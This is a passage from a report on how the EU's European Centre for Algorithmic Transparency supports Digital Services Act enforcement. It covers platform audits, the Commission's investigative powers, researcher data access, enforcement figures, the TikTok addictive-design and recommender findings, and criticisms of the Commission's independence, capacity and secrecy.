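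This was a model study under the FAccT review's distinction, because the team worked with stored data and did not test Kuaishou's live recommender. Its method is closer to HUMAINT's earlier research than to an audit, but its subject, reducing users' exposure to unwanted content, is directly relevant to the DSA. At the same conference, JRC researchers presented work on the fairness of a newer type of recommender and a plan to study which features of YouTube videos hold children's attention.

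Generative AI brings the two kinds of study closer together, because platforms' services now include models that produce content as well as select it. Researchers can test what such a model is able to produce and audit what users actually receive. ECAT made generative AI the main subject of its third annual research workshop, scheduled for 25 November 2026 in Seville. In its call for contributions, ECAT asked how generative AI affects addiction, children and exposure to illegal content, and whether using it to personalise recommendations changes the risks of recommender systems. It welcomed research on the AI Act as well as the DSA, and gave priority to work on generative AI and to studies that had used data available under the DSA.

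## What the Digital Services Act added to the JRC's role

Under the DSA, the Commission can compel the largest platforms to hand over data and explain their algorithms, and ECAT's technical staff help it do so. AI Watch had no comparable access and could not compel companies to provide it. The new powers belong to the Commission as a whole, however. DG CONNECT runs the cases, and the Commission takes the decisions and sets any fines.

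### Three kinds of audit

The word "audit" covers three activities under the DSA, and ECAT has a different part in each.

Outside researchers study a platform with test accounts, public data or donated records, and ECAT's enforcement team does such research too.

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large services to hire a firm every year to audit whether they meet their duties under the Act. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The audit firms followed ISAE 3000, an assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, watched staff carry out procedures, interviewed managers and repeated some checks themselves. These methods can establish that a control existed on the day of the visit. They work well for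 accounting systems, which change little, but less well for recommender systems, which respond to every user.

Solarova and colleagues found that the firms used inconsistent methods and rarely tested the algorithms in depth. They also cite earlier research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed these false explanations. Solarova and colleagues propose that compliance auditors also simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, as outside researchers do. They warn that a firm may depend financially on the platform it audits.

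The audit reports go to the Commission. ECAT helped prepare the detailed rules for these audits and very probably reads the reports, although the Commission mentioned only companies' transparency reports and risk assessments when it announced ECAT's tasks in 2023.

Only the Commission can formally investigate whether a very large service is meeting its systemic-risk duties. DG CONNECT can ask ECAT for help, and FedScoop reports that ECAT helps write the technical questions the Commission puts to companies. ECAT was also to inspect companies' systems "whenever required by the Commission", according to IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals. In its August newsletter, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) reported that it had contributed to case investigations but did not name them.

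### The Commission's powers

Articles 64 to 82 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) set out how the Commission supervises very large services. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop "Union expertise and capabilities", which fairly describes ECAT's purpose, but none of these articles names ECAT. The Commission could therefore reorganise the centre without amending them.

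It can use the following powers even before it opens formal proceedings:

- Requests for information (Article 67) may go to the company, its auditors or anyone else likely to know about a suspected breach. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can fine a company that fails to reply. It can fine a company for a misleading answer in either case, by up to 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover.
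- Interviews (Article 68) require the person's consent.
- Inspections (Article 69) allow officials to enter premises, copy records and question staff. They can also require access to the company's algorithms and IT systems, with explanations of how these work.
- Monitoring orders (Article 72) can oblige a company to open its databases and algorithms to the Commission, explain them and keep relevant documents. The Commission may appoint outside experts to help.

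The Commission can authorise other people to accompany its inspectors, so ECAT's researchers could take part in inspections. Researchers who can question the engineers and read the code have far better evidence than those who have to infer how a recommender works from a few test accounts.

Before deciding that a company has broken the law, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply. The company also has a right to see the Commission's file, within limits that protect business secrets and internal documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

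The case against X, formerly Twitter, followed most of these steps. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) compares the Commission's first request, of 12 October 2023, with its decision to open proceedings on 18 December. The request concerned illegal content, disinformation and other risks. The decision listed five suspected failings: X's risk assessment and mitigation, its handling of reports of illegal content, its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. In July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the last three, after studying internal company documents and interviewing experts. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve documents and requested access to X's APIs. It fined X €120 million in December 2025.

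The law also restricts how ECAT can use such evidence. Under Article 79, the Commission may use information from requests, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of the DSA. An ECAT scientist who sees a platform's internal data during a case presumably cannot reuse it in a general study of AI. AI Watch, which worked largely with material it could publish, did not face this restriction.

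### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 lets vetted researchers outside the Commission obtain data from a very large service to study systemic risks. The service must also give eligible researchers prompt access to data that is already public on its site or app. Platform data was difficult to obtain before the DSA, according to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, a study of how these provisions work in practice.

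ECAT helped draft the delegated act on data access, a set of detailed Commission rules that supplements the Digital Services Act, but it does not decide whether a company has complied. Agence Europe reported that in January 2024 the Commission asked 17 services what they had done to give researchers access to public data. The Commission's preliminary view was that X broke the law by charging for its API and prohibiting scraping. In October 2025, according to IT-Online, the Commission also made preliminary findings about TikTok's treatment of researchers.

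This access also affects ECAT's work, because outside researchers can find problems that the Commission then investigates. They can also publish results from the data they obtain, whereas ECAT's evidence usually remains in a case file.

### The enforcement record

In his May 2025 talk, ECAT's head, Pena Fernández, listed DSA enforcement figures under the title of ECAT's contributions, including 25 designated services and 68 formal requests for information. The text of his slides then runs two figures together as "103", one for formal proceedings and one for the analysis and monitoring of elections.

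The European Commission's own list of enforcement actions suggests that he meant ten proceedings and three elections. It shows ten openings of proceedings before 27 May 2025, if Facebook and Instagram count separately when one action against Meta covers both. By the same method, the list gives 67 requests for information up to that date, one fewer than Pena's figure. It has since grown:

| Commission activity | Pena Fernández, May 2025 | European Commission, 6 November 2026 |
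|---|---:|---:|
| Services currently designated | 25 | 28 |
| Requests for information | 68 | 76 |
| Openings of proceedings | probably 10 | 18 |

The later totals for requests and proceedings include Stripchat, which lost its designation in 2025. The list does not count elections, so Pena's third figure has no later equivalent. The Commission had not fined anyone under the DSA when he gave his talk, but by November 2026 it had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

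The newly designated services include ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Until then, ECAT had used its knowledge of general-purpose AI mainly for the AI Act. That knowledge is now directly relevant to a service supervised under the DSA.

These figures measure the Commission's activity, and much of the work behind them took place in DG CONNECT. Pena's slides also list more specific contributions by ECAT. It had helped with three delegated acts, including those on data access and on methods for counting users. It had also completed three reports on systemic risk and provided guidance on seven categories of risk and more than 40 risk scenarios.

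### The TikTok case

TikTok has the longest entry in the Commission's list. The main proceedings opened on 19 February 2024 and concern addictive design, harmful "rabbit holes" of similar videos and the protection of minors, among other matters. ECAT's expertise should matter in this case because recommender systems are central to its research.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission said TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's protective measures weak because users could easily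 dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender.

The DSA does not use the term "addictive design". *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, traces the legal basis for regulating such design mainly to Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing systemic risks. It also cites Article 25, which prohibits manipulative interfaces, and Article 28, on protecting minors.

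The Commission's evidence consisted of TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, along with a review of scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission did not mention any experiments with test accounts in its announcement. Internal data may be more useful for this question, because a test account can show what TikTok recommends after a certain video, but only TikTok has full figures on how long real teenagers stay on the app at night.

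A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission issued another set of preliminary findings on 24 July, which concerned the protection of minors, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026).

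On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to the recommender system itself. Its concern, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the findings as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly.

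The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences users state explicitly, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. It considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gave users direct control (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). When the Commission updated its list that day, it had not made a final decision on any of the three sets of findings from 2026.

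Amnesty International had reached similar conclusions earlier. Two of its studies, cited in Dittmer (2026), *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, found that TikTok's feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

Neither the February nor the November announcement mentions ECAT. The closest thing to a public credit is Pena's May 2025 slide, which lists TikTok among the formal cases ECAT contributed to. By then there had been three sets of proceedings against TikTok, and the slide does not specify which ECAT worked on or what it did.

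JRC research by De Toni and colleagues found that viewing time does not reveal which videos are unwanted, which supports the Commission's objection to relying on it. Their method also used explicit feedback. These similarities suggest a possible link, but the announcements do not cite the paper, and similar ideas are common in research on recommender systems. Outsiders cannot measure how much ECAT contributed to the TikTok case.

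### Independence, capacity and secrecy

Critics of DSA enforcement question whether the Commission is independent enough to supervise platforms. A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, notes that the DSA requires the national authorities that enforce it to have "complete independence" but sets no similar requirement for the Commission. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warns that enforcement may become too strict or too lenient. It argues that the DSA is an ideal candidate for transfer to an independent agency because the law is under intense political pressure over free speech, including threats of retaliation from the United States.

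Neither criticises ECAT by name, but both criticise the institution it belongs to. Pena describes the JRC's knowledge as independent and based on evidence, and ECAT's scientists work in a different department from the officials who run the cases. Companies can also contest the evidence and appeal to the Court. These safeguards are useful once the Commission has brought a case, but they offer little protection if it drops one for political reasons, since the Court would have no fine to review and ECAT could not continue the case alone.

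Capacity is a more practical concern. Helming of AlgorithmWatch pointed out the uncompetitive salaries to FedScoop, and an ECAT researcher cited the lack of standard methods for evaluating algorithms as another difficulty. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* argues more broadly that the Commission cannot verify all the information from platforms by itself. ECAT's unit had fewer than 40 people at the last published count, some of them working on the AI Act, which was too few to examine 28 services in depth at the same time.

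The Digital Services Act lets the Commission draw on expertise beyond ECAT. National authorities must make their expertise available, and the Commission can appoint outside experts. In July 2024 DG CONNECT also invited bids for technical assistance worth an estimated €12 million over up to three years. The contractors were to build early-warning tools and gather evidence on risks in particular countries, online marketplaces and advertising. Outside help reduces ECAT's workload, but the Commission still needs enough expertise of its own to judge the contractors' work.

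The objection about secrecy is the best documented. The Commission does not publish its requests for information, and *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* found it unclear how ECAT and DG CONNECT divide their work. ECAT had also removed or hidden a web page that named the members of its teams. *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) likewise found "surprisingly limited insight" into how the Commission investigates platforms. The Commission refused to release X's risk assessment because it presumed that all documents related to DSA enforcement were confidential. In November 2024 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, gave the preliminary view that applying this presumption to the risk assessment was maladministration.

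There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company that knew which tests investigators planned might change its system or prepare its answers, and the law protects business secrets. The Commission must still publish its final decisions. As of November 2026, its list linked to the full decisions on the X and Temu fines, but only to a press release on AliExpress.

Part of Helming's criticism goes too far. She found no publications on the DSA, systemic risks or inspections in ECAT's repository, but the page she cited is HUMAINT's publication list on the AI Watch site, which may not include the rest of the unit's work. ECAT staff published a review of methods for auditing platforms three months later, and by 2026 ECAT was also announcing publications to help platforms identify risks and ways to reduce them. Her narrower criticism, that ECAT's papers do not draw on its privileged access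 to platforms, is harder to answer, though she acknowledged that the law may forbid this.
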